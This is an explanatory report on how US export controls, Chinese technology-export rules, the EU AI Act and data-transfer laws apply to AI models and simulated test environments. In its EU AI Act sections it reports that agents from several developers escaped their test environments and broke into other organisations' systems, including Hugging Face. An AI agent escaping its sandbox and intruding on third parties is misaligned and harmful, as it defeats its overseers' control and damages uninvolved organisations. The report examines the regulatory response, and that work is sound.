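Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a court to block. BIS's November rule on rented chips relied on the narrower theory that renting out a chip is a way of using it. It therefore remains unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, and the department could still send a similar letter to another developer.

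### ECCN 4E091, the earlier control on weights

BIS usually controls a product by adding it to its control list. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and a company can look up its product to see which destinations need a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created such an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It covered closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A set of chips just under the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule would need more than four years at peak speed to perform that many operations.

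The entry covered a definable object, the model's weights, and a visible act, their export. If the Californian developer in the worked example had trained a model above the threshold, copying its weights to Malaysia would have been an export of a listed item. A hospital in Lyon that sent questions to the same model in California would have been receiving a service, so the entry would not have applied.

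Morrison Foerster notes that BIS did not formally remove the entry for model weights from the EAR until 19 November 2026. The entry was therefore still in the EAR, though unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he did not use it. It would not have stopped foreigners from querying Fable 5 in any case.

As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could describe the technical features that worry it and put models that have them into 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the main list. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence, which would have spared Anthropic the surprise. But BIS would have to define a dangerous capability precisely enough for a company to test for it, and that was the subject of the June dispute.

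### A simulated environment abroad that calls an American model

Many simulated environments contain a language model, which may play the customers or patients, or grade the agent's work. If the Israeli supplier in the worked example uses Fable 5 to play the synthetic patients in its mock hospital, those patients stop working on the evening of 12 June because the supplier loses access to the model. The rest of the hospital's software keeps running in Israel.

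The supplier has no say in this, and no American official needs to contact it or ask Israel for help. The United States enforces the order against Anthropic in California, and this affects programs in every country that call the model. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check their internal tools, autonomous agents and testing environments for such calls, including automatic ones. Some systems switch to an older model when the first is unavailable. A simulation that did so on 12 June would have kept running with the older model playing the patients, and the developer could not reliably compare an agent's scores from before and after the switch.

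When the American model works as an agent in a foreign supplier's environment, its commands travel to the supplier's machines abroad. The supplier arguably has no access to the model, because it can't put its own questions to it. But under the theory that a model's answers can be controlled technology, its commands might be too. These are mostly clicks and form entries in a mock hospital, but may include working attack code in a cyber range.

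The order would also have been surprisingly lenient towards the developer in the variant, whose parent is in Shanghai. The EAR's definition of a foreign person covers organisations that are not incorporated in the United States, which excludes a Californian company whoever owns it. On its face, the order therefore barred a British government laboratory but not the Chinese-owned developer, apart from any foreign nationals on its staff. BIS closed this kind of gap in section 744.24, which depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

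The order would not have interrupted a supplier that ran its patients on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The supplier would already have had the file on its own servers, and the Commerce Department would have had no company it could order to switch the model off.

### Foreign evaluators

UK AISI had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Because the institute is part of a foreign government, the order barred it from both models. The exemption of 26 June went to American organisations. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also applied to cyber defenders from international partners. Anthropic announced no exception for testers when it disabled the models. It is unclear whether AISI was running tests at the time or the company kept a separate channel open for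 it.

AISI's loss of access in September is better documented, although no export order was in force then. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI for testing, the first time it had left the institute out. American organisations did get the model beforehand. The British government replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access to Mythos 5.1 either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

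Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI might not receive the two companies' next models and that the White House had asked to test new models first. The White House needs no statute to make such a request, and a foreign evaluator has nothing to challenge in court. AISI relies on developers agreeing to testing, so a developer can exclude it by not sending the model.

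### Woodward and Rogoyski on dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, treat the June order as a warning to every country without a leading AI developer. They call the United States and China producer states and the rest dependent states. They argue that dependence on foreign models is a security risk because the strongest models are becoming part of national cyber defence and a producer state can now cut off access within days.

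Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of countries can solve this problem by training their own models. They cite estimates that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, it would cost 8 to 43 times as much in three years. They recommend cheaper measures, including negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, keeping open-weight models in reserve and pooling resources with neighbours.

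The June episode supports less of this than it first seems to. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few hospitals or banks can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Americans were also locked out for the first two weeks. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argued in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The better evidence for Woodward and Rogoyski is the four days from 26 June, when the government chose American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5.

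They also describe the danger as prospective and concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A government with limited money might reasonably fix those failings first.

Their remedies also have problems. They compare frontier models to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Europe built Galileo because it could not be certain that Washington would never deny it the signal, and they conclude that assurances between allies are never fully credible. A negotiated guarantee of access would have the same weakness, but it might still be worth having if it required notice before a cut-off or let hospitals and testers keep their access for a time.

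Running models domestically helps only with models whose weights a country can obtain. For a closed American model, the country would have to persuade the developer to send the weights abroad, which is the clearest kind of export and the easiest for the US government to forbid. Open-weight models are improving, and a joint British and American evaluation in July found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was narrowing the gap in hacking ability. But most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that Beijing could restrict later generations.

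### China's controls on algorithms

China can do so through its export control law. Its commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added personalised content recommendation to the technologies that need a licence. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to hand over the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos, which gave China a say in the sale.

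China's regulations on technology trade define exports as transfers of technology from China to other countries through trade, investment or cooperation, including licences and technical services as well as outright sales. The sale of a company to a foreign buyer can therefore count as an export.

In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, which makes an AI agent. Manus's founders had started the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore earlier that year. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. Formally, an American company was buying a Singaporean one, so China's claim to jurisdiction depended on where the founders had developed the technology.

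Beijing's position in such a case is weaker than Washington's was in June, when the Commerce Department needed only one letter to a company in San Francisco. Chinese officials can't enter Meta's offices in California or seize software in Singapore. They can put pressure on founders, employees and investors who live in China or have family and assets there, and make Meta's other business with Chinese companies harder.

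Neither government can recall weights that a developer has already published. A country that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it in simulations as long as it has the chips to run it, but it may not get the next version.

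## The European Union's AI Act and tests run outside Europe

The United States and China enforce their export rules mainly against companies at home. The European Union has few leading AI developers of its own, so its AI Act depends on companies wanting European customers. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to a developer in California or Shanghai once it offers a model in the EU, wherever its computers are. But developers do much of their work in simulated environments before release, and the Act exempts most testing at that stage. In 2026, agents from several American developers escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, then had to take a position on whether the exemption still protected those developers.

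### Who has to comply

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* sets the law's territorial scope. Three of its categories matter for tests abroad:

- companies that place an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, or put a system into service there, whether or not they are based in the EU
- organisations based in the EU that use an AI system in their work, which the Act calls deployers
- companies based elsewhere that provide or use an AI system, if its output is for use in the EU

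A model here is the trained network, and a system is the product around it, such as a chatbot or an agent with a browser. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks. The rule about output applies only to systems.

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the EU market when a company first makes it available there for distribution or use, whether paid or free. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, this includes offering the model for download, through a cloud service or inside a chatbot.

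The Californian developer in the worked example therefore comes under the Act if it sells its hospital agent to German clinics. The Malaysian chips and the Israeli servers make no difference, and neither does the Shanghai parent in the variant, although ownership is decisive under the American rule on rented chips. The German patient records don't bring the developer under the Act either, though EU data protection law has separate rules for them. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a cyber range exercise for an army falls outside it.

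### The exclusion for testing before release

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it is placed on the market or put into service. The activity must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment", to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept the exclusion. Lawmakers adopted it on 8 July, in the same week that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models.

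A run that loses the exclusion falls under the Act only if the company also fits one of the categories in Article 2.

If the Californian developer trains an unreleased agent in the mock hospital, with no route to the internet, the exclusion applies because this is development in a simulated environment. It would apply equally in a data centre in Frankfurt, because it depends on the stage of the work, not on where the computers are. But if the developer already sells the same model in Europe and tests it for new faults in the same hospital, the exclusion doesn't apply, because the test no longer comes before release.

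A live internet connection makes the answer less certain. FutureWorld scores agents on real-world outcomes, so it is hard to call it wholly simulated. An agent that only reads public web pages changes very little outside the test, but one that places orders with a real Dutch shop involves its staff and stock, which looks much more like testing in real-world conditions. Even so, a developer training a general agent may not yet have a system with a fixed purpose, and it is not checking conformity with the EU AI Act. The Act's procedure for real-world tests, which requires a testing plan, was written for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. A developer could therefore lose the exclusion without having a procedure designed for its kind of test. The Act would also apply only if there were a European connection. The Dutch orders might count as output used in the EU, but a run that visited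 only American sites would have no such output.

Suppose the escaped agent in the worked example copies documents from a server in Lyon instead of Australia. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists think the Act does not apply to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend.

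The official has a reasonable argument about the exclusion. Taking documents from a stranger in Lyon is not testing in any ordinary sense, and a developer shouldn't be able to rely on that label once its test has gone wrong. The second step is harder to support, because Article 2 has no category for a model that merely affects the EU market, and the developer has not offered this one to anybody. The closest category is output used in the EU, but recital 22, which explains that rule, refers to output that is "intended to be used in the Union", and nobody intended the break-in. Article 3(57) doesn't help either, because it describes a planned test of a system's intended purpose.

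The critics therefore have the better argument when a developer sells nothing in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic sell there, so the Commission can rely on the duties they already have as providers of general-purpose models.

### Duties that begin before release

The heaviest of these duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A set of chips just under the American threshold for rentals could perform that many operations in about five months at peak speed. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will, which may be before training ends.

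Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by having testers attack it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders

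Most large developers have agreed to show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with a chapter on safety and security. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that the Code requires measures throughout a model's life, including development before release. Signatories may continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Their report on each model must describe how they have used it, including to develop or evaluate other models.

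These duties cover much of what a company does abroad before a planned European release. If the Californian developer tests its next model in an Israeli cyber range this winter and releases it in Europe in the spring, the test forms part of the evidence for its risk assessment. The Israeli supplier has no duty to the AI Office, but the developer may need the supplier's logs to explain what happened. If an agent escapes the range and this amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach, signatories to the Code have five days to send an initial report.

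*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, whose agents also escaped from Irregular's environment, has not signed. Article 55 still binds Meta if it sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, but Meta has to show compliance another way.

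The duties are much weaker when a model never reaches the market. Zhang Ying (2026), writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu, concludes from three of the Act's definitions that the duties on evaluation, incidents and security all depend on release. A general-purpose model does not include one used for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On that reading, a developer that shelves a new model before release because it broke into a company in Lyon owes the AI Office no incident report for that model.

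Pistillo separates the question of what a company must do before it releases a model that the Act will cover from the question of whether the Act covers a model that the company uses only internally. The Code is fairly clear on the first question, but the second is much less settled.

### Models that stay inside the company

The dispute gained practical importance after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the intrusion. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites this finding and warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is outside the Act.

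Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four possible grounds for applying the Act to internal use. The most direct is the definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An American developer whose Dublin staff use an internal coding agent would meet this definition even if it never sold the agent. The other grounds are the wording on placing systems on the market, the category of deployers based in the EU, and the rule on output.

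The argument that the Act applies because a system's output is used in the EU may be too broad to be convincing. If an internal agent in San Francisco writes part of a program that the company sells in Spain, someone could argue that people in Spain use the agent's output. The Act would then cover almost every internal coding agent at a company with European customers, and lawmakers would probably have said so plainly if they had wanted that.

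A further objection is that under Article 2 companies can "put into service" systems but can only place models on the market, so using a bare model internally would not count. Apollo Research replies that leading developers build the models they use internally into systems with tools and permissions. Recital 97 treats a provider's own model as placed on the market once the provider has built it into a system that it sells or puts into service, but it excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind companies by themselves, so Recital 97 does not settle the matter for either side.

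Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo treats this exemption as narrow. An agent that also writes code for a commercial product would not qualify. The exemption is more likely to cover the internal research model in the Hugging Face case, since the text does not clearly exclude commercial research. The model most involved in the incident may therefore be one of the hardest to regulate under the Act.

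Pistillo also accepts that testing before internal use begins is arguably excluded. Once an internal agent is in service in the EU, later tests of it may lose the exclusion. OpenAI staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release, and a developer may run a great many tests in that time. Under this reading, a developer could avoid losing the exclusion by keeping its European employees away from new models until release.

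California's Senate Bill 53 is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Many leading developers are based in California, so the state can also enforce the duty where the work happens.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. The AI Office supervises these models directly, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Office's powers to request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines.

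| Power | What the Commission can do | What it relies on when the developer is abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and other information about compliance | Truthful answers from the company |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access through an interface or to the source code | The company opening that access |
| Article 93 | Ask the provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The company's wish to keep selling in the EU |
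| Article 101 | Fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Money or business in the EU |

Three percent of a company's turnover exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives a maximum of 7% for the Act as a whole, but that applies to banned practices, not to the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or refusing access to a model.

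A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must normally appoint a representative in the EU before selling there. The representative is the AI Office's contact and keeps documents for it. The 2024 text of the articles on general-purpose models gives officials no power to inspect the developer's premises, and a search in the United States would need American consent in any case. Older American safeguard plans for supercomputers did include a contractual right to visit.

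The Commission can get some information without visiting a site. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report, says that the Commission reserves the right to interview companies' staff, has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and was adding 38 people to the AI Office. An engineer's description of a badly sealed test environment could be more useful than a tour of the building that houses the servers. The Commission can also make a provider's voluntary commitments on systemic risk binding, and a provider could use that procedure to offer outside checks on its test environments.

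Before August 2026, the Commission could request access to a model but could not require it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview had produced no such offer. UK AISI, which has no comparable legal powers, had already tested Mythos. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access in such a case, provided that the model falls under the Act. Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected partners, and a company in that position could argue that it had not placed the model on the EU market.

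American political pressure is another limit. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a high price, according to Soares. The Commission may hesitate to fine an American developer over a test whose victims were mostly outside Europe.

### The first requests for information

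OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, Commission officials said on 31 July. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the AI Office's first requests under its new powers to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks on compliance.

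The Commission did not name the recipients of its requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that some providers did not receive one because they had already held close talks with the Commission, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

Virkkunen convened the Act's panel of scientific experts on 9 October, then confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, Punto Informatico reported. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presented the investigation as the first real test of the rules. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx. The October letters reportedly covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, which closely matches the August requests,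 so it isn't clear how much of their content was new. It was also unclear whether the letters were simple requests or formal decisions. By mid-October the Commission had established no breach and imposed no penalty.

The choice of subjects lets the Commission postpone the hardest legal question, which is whether the Act covers an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in Europe, so the AI Office can ask how they secure and evaluate those models without first settling that question. The Commission would have to answer it if it tried to fine a company for the escape itself. The company could then challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice, which would have to choose between the official's reading of the Act and the critics'.

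### Ways around the Act

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) examine how a company might follow the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. They call this "avoision", a mixture of avoidance and evasion. Because the Act was new, they had little evidence of companies doing this and drew mainly on examples from other fields of law.

Moving its servers would do little to help a company avoid Article 2, since the Act covers a provider that sells in the EU wherever it trains. Yew and colleagues see more scope for avoiding copyright rules this way. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training in another country. Yew and colleagues also cite an American case in which Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply because the processing took place on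 remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address. A European court might likewise consider where the affected people are, though the American ruling would not bind it.

Another way around the Act is to put a person between the system and its European users. Suppose a company in Singapore runs a simulation of 10,000 French voters, and an analyst there reads the results and writes a memo for a client in Paris. The company can argue that the client is using the analyst's judgement, not the system's output. It could make a similar argument if ordinary software turned the model's results into a fixed score before anyone in Europe saw them. Recital 22 is meant to prevent this sort of circumvention and covers output intended for use in the EU. Yew and colleagues doubt that it fully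 succeeds, because the company can still dispute whether an AI system produced what the client received. That argument looks weak if the analyst merely copies the figures, but it gets stronger as the analyst does more of the work.

A company might also describe commercial work as research, but the exemption requires research to be the sole purpose, so the company would have to keep the model out of its products. Yew and colleagues worry that results could later leak into commercial projects. A simulated environment makes this easy, because a developer can train an experimental model in a cyber range and then use its successful attacks as training data for a model it sells. The AI Office could discover the connection from the commercial model's documentation, if the developer recorded it honestly.

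Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems. That could matter to a small company, but it is trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model. Large developers are therefore more likely to be avoiding delay and disclosure than the expense.

The simplest way to avoid the Act is to keep a model out of Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer whose model ends up in another company's European product may not count as its provider if it has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU, according to BCLP. Saying so in the terms of use may not be enough. Slaughter and May (2026) cite Commission guidelines on high-risk systems that discuss the limits of relying on such terms, and a developer that bars Europeans in its terms but bills European customers would have a weak case. If the exclusion is genuine, the developer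 gives up the European market for that model, and the AI Office has no authority over the tests behind it. A developer that reserves its strongest models for its own researchers in California loses no European sales by keeping those models out of the EU.

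## Data transfer rules for the personal records a simulation is built from

The German patient records in the worked example do not bring the Californian developer under the AI Act, but the hospital group still needs a lawful way to send the records to Israel. The EU restricts the export of even one identifiable patient's record. For medical records, China reserves its strictest procedure for transfers covering 10,000 patients or more. The United States has no general rule against sending medical records abroad, but since April 2025 it has restricted large transfers to recipients connected with China and five other countries.

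### How real people's data get into a simulation

A developer building a realistic simulated hospital can copy a working database and replace the names with codes, but every row still describes a real patient. Synthetic patient records are usually generated from real ones too. Human testers are a less obvious source of personal data. A developer may pay them to carry out tasks on a copied website and record their clicks, screens and comments for an agent to learn from.

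Some researchers simulate particular people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults in mid-2024, for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and about subjects such as arrests in the family. The participants also answered surveys, then answered them again two weeks later. To simulate a person, the researchers put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would.

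The first results, posted in November 2024, used the model GPT-4o, and a newer version repeats the analysis with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In the newer version, simulations built from interviews matched 69.4% of a person's answers to a standard social survey, compared with 60.4% for simulations given only basic demographic facts and 72.8% for those given both interviews and other survey answers. The participants agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The model could also infer things that people had not said, for example that a full-time student probably had no workplace supervisor.

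Under data protection law, a guess about an identifiable person can be personal data too. The interview transcript goes into the prompt, so if the model runs in another country, the transcript crosses the border whenever someone questions the simulated person. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. EU law limits organisations to the personal data they need for their purpose, so a European regulator could cite that result against a builder who claimed to need the full transcript.

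Stanford University holds the interviews, and the participants consented only to academic use. The researchers have not released the interviews or the simulations built from them. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour, but the consent terms prevent it from using the data commercially.

Later projects don't rely on this kind of consent. *InterviewSim* (2026) simulates real individuals from publicly available interviews, so its subjects need not have agreed to take part. *S²-MAS* (2026) provides 500 million personas calibrated against real survey data. No survey is that large, so very few of the personas can correspond to a respondent. A regulator would therefore have a much stronger case over a leaked *InterviewSim* profile than over a leaked *S²-MAS* persona.

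### The GDPR abroad, and why viewing counts as a transfer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to organisations established in the EU. It also applies to organisations elsewhere that target or monitor people in the EU, according to Data Protection Report's *EDPB Guidelines on the interplay between Article 3 and the provisions* (2023). Using a simulated hospital built from German records doesn't by itself bring the Californian developer under the GDPR. The developer probably would be covered if it recorded freelancers in Poland as they practised on a copied website, because it would be monitoring their behaviour in the EU.

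The GDPR can apply to companies outside the EU, but enforcing it against them is difficult. Between 2022 and 2024 the French, Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities each fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, between €20 million and €30.5 million. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, disputed that the GDPR applied to it.

The transfer rules let regulators act against the exporter, a company in their own jurisdiction. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, interprets these rules in *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3*. An organisation makes a transfer when it is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question and sends personal data, or makes them available, to a separate organisation outside the European Economic Area.

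Opening an account for someone or accepting a request for remote access can be enough to make data available, according to JD Supra's *Updated EU Data Transfers Guidance*. Mondaq's *EDPB Publishes Final Guidelines on Cross Border Transfer of Personal Data* adds that showing the data on a screen abroad is enough, so the server can stay in Frankfurt. In an EDPB example reproduced on Issuu, an employee of a Polish company who opens its database on a business trip abroad does not make a transfer, because he isn't a separate organisation.

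The rule covers viewing data from abroad because it carries the same danger as sending a file. ByrneWallace Shields' *What is a personal data transfer* lists the board's concerns as conflicting local laws, access by foreign governments and the difficulty of enforcing people's rights abroad. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data without adequate protection. TikTok said it would appeal.

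This affects how a run can be divided between countries. If the Israeli supplier keeps real German records in its mock hospital, each screen it sends to the agent makes some of those records available to the Californian developer and to the data centre operator in Malaysia. The supplier's contract with the hospital group would have to permit this. If the patients on the screen are synthetic and anonymous, the transfer rules don't apply to that traffic.

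### Permitted routes for German records

The easiest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. The Commission made one for Israel in 2011 and confirmed it in January 2024. In 2023 it adopted one for American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025.

To send records to a country such as Malaysia, the exporter normally needs another safeguard. National Law Review's *EDPB Issues Guidelines Clarifying What Constitutes International Data Transfer* lists standard contractual clauses, binding rules within a corporate group, codes of conduct, certification and contracts that a regulator has approved individually. There are also narrow exceptions, such as a patient's explicit consent. An exporter that uses standard contractual clauses must check whether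 the destination's laws would stop the recipient from complying with them. If so, the exporter must add protection or stop the transfer.

Member states can set stricter rules than the EU's. Since July 2024, German social security law has allowed hospitals to process health data with cloud services only in Europe or in countries with an adequacy decision, and the provider must have an establishment in Germany. Even if both parties signed the EU's standard contractual clauses, a German hospital probably couldn't hire a Malaysian cloud company to run a simulation built from its patient records.

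### When records stop being personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a builder can avoid the transfer rules by removing everything that could realistically identify a patient before export. Anonymity is harder to prove when a model generates the patients, because a trained model can retain details of its training data. Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB about this in 2024.

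In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB rejected the idea that training always makes personal data anonymous. The developer must show that two probabilities are insignificant, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model
- that someone could obtain such data, even by accident, by putting questions to the model

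A model whose purpose is to reproduce a person's data can't pass. One of the board's examples is a model tuned to imitate someone's voice, and a model trained to answer as a named interviewee would probably fail for the same reason. A generator that produces typical patients might pass, but the builder would need evidence, such as tests in which attackers try to recover real records.

The opinion also covers a developer that trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous. If the model's later use involves no personal data, the board considers that the GDPR does not apply to that use and that the earlier breach does not make that use unlawful. A regulator could therefore fine the builder of a synthetic hospital for taking the original records but be unable to stop others from using the finished simulation.

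Coded records may not be personal data for the Israeli supplier, because the German hospital group has the key to the codes and the supplier does not. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered coded comments that an EU banking agency had passed to the consultancy Deloitte. It held that such data are not always personal for a recipient that can't identify the people behind them. The European Data Protection Board adopted this approach in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), on which it took comments until 30 October 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another.

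Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) points out that, under this approach, coded data remain personal for the hospital and for processors, meaning companies that handle the data on its behalf, but may not be personal for an independent recipient. A supplier that builds a simulation to the hospital's order is probably a processor. One that receives the records to make its own product might be able to call them anonymous, but detailed hospital histories are hard to anonymise because a rare diagnosis and an admission date may be enough to identify someone.

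EU governments want to write the approach into the GDPR. On 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position that keeps the definition of personal data and adds an article on coded data (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position is not law, and talks with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

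### The American rule on bulk sensitive data

The American rule protects national security more than privacy. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) restricts deals that would give certain foreign recipients access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Targeting Bulk Sensitive Personal and U.S. Government-Related Data*, the rule took effect on 8 April 2025, and duties to check and audit some deals followed on 6 October.

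The countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, as listed in CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*. The rule also covers foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by such a country or its companies, wherever they operate, and most people who live in those countries or work for those companies. A set of data becomes "bulk" when the same parties exchange data on more than a fixed number of Americans within 12 months:

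| Kind of data | Threshold (more than) |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
| Listed personal identifiers in combination | 100,000 people |

The thresholds apply even to anonymised or encrypted data. To justify this, the department cited an investigation in which the magazine WIRED bought advertising and location data from an American broker and used it to follow devices in and out of military bases in Germany, revealing where soldiers worked and when.

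The consequences depend on the type of deal. The rule prohibits data brokerage, which includes selling data and licensing access to it. An American supplier therefore can't sell a Chinese developer access to a mock hospital that contains the records of 12,000 real Americans. If the supplier sells to an Israeli company instead, the contract must forbid the buyer from passing the data on to a country of concern.

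The rule is less strict about cloud contracts, which Tandem's *What the DOJ's New Security Rule Means for Financial Institutions* classifies as vendor agreements. It allows these if the American customer follows security requirements set by CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The customer must use measures such as encryption or masking to keep the restricted provider from reading the data in a usable form. An encrypted backup can meet this requirement more easily than a simulation, which has to decrypt patient records to display them.

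The variant in the worked example, a Californian developer with a parent in Shanghai, is less clear. The developer is an American company under the rule, so it may receive the records, but its parent may not. One of the rule's examples describes an American subsidiary that trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells access worldwide, including to its parent. The subsidiary breaches the rule if it knows or should know that customers can extract the training data by asking the chatbot for it. A synthetic patient population that reproduced real Americans' records would raise the same problem.

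### China's thresholds and the exemption for foreign data

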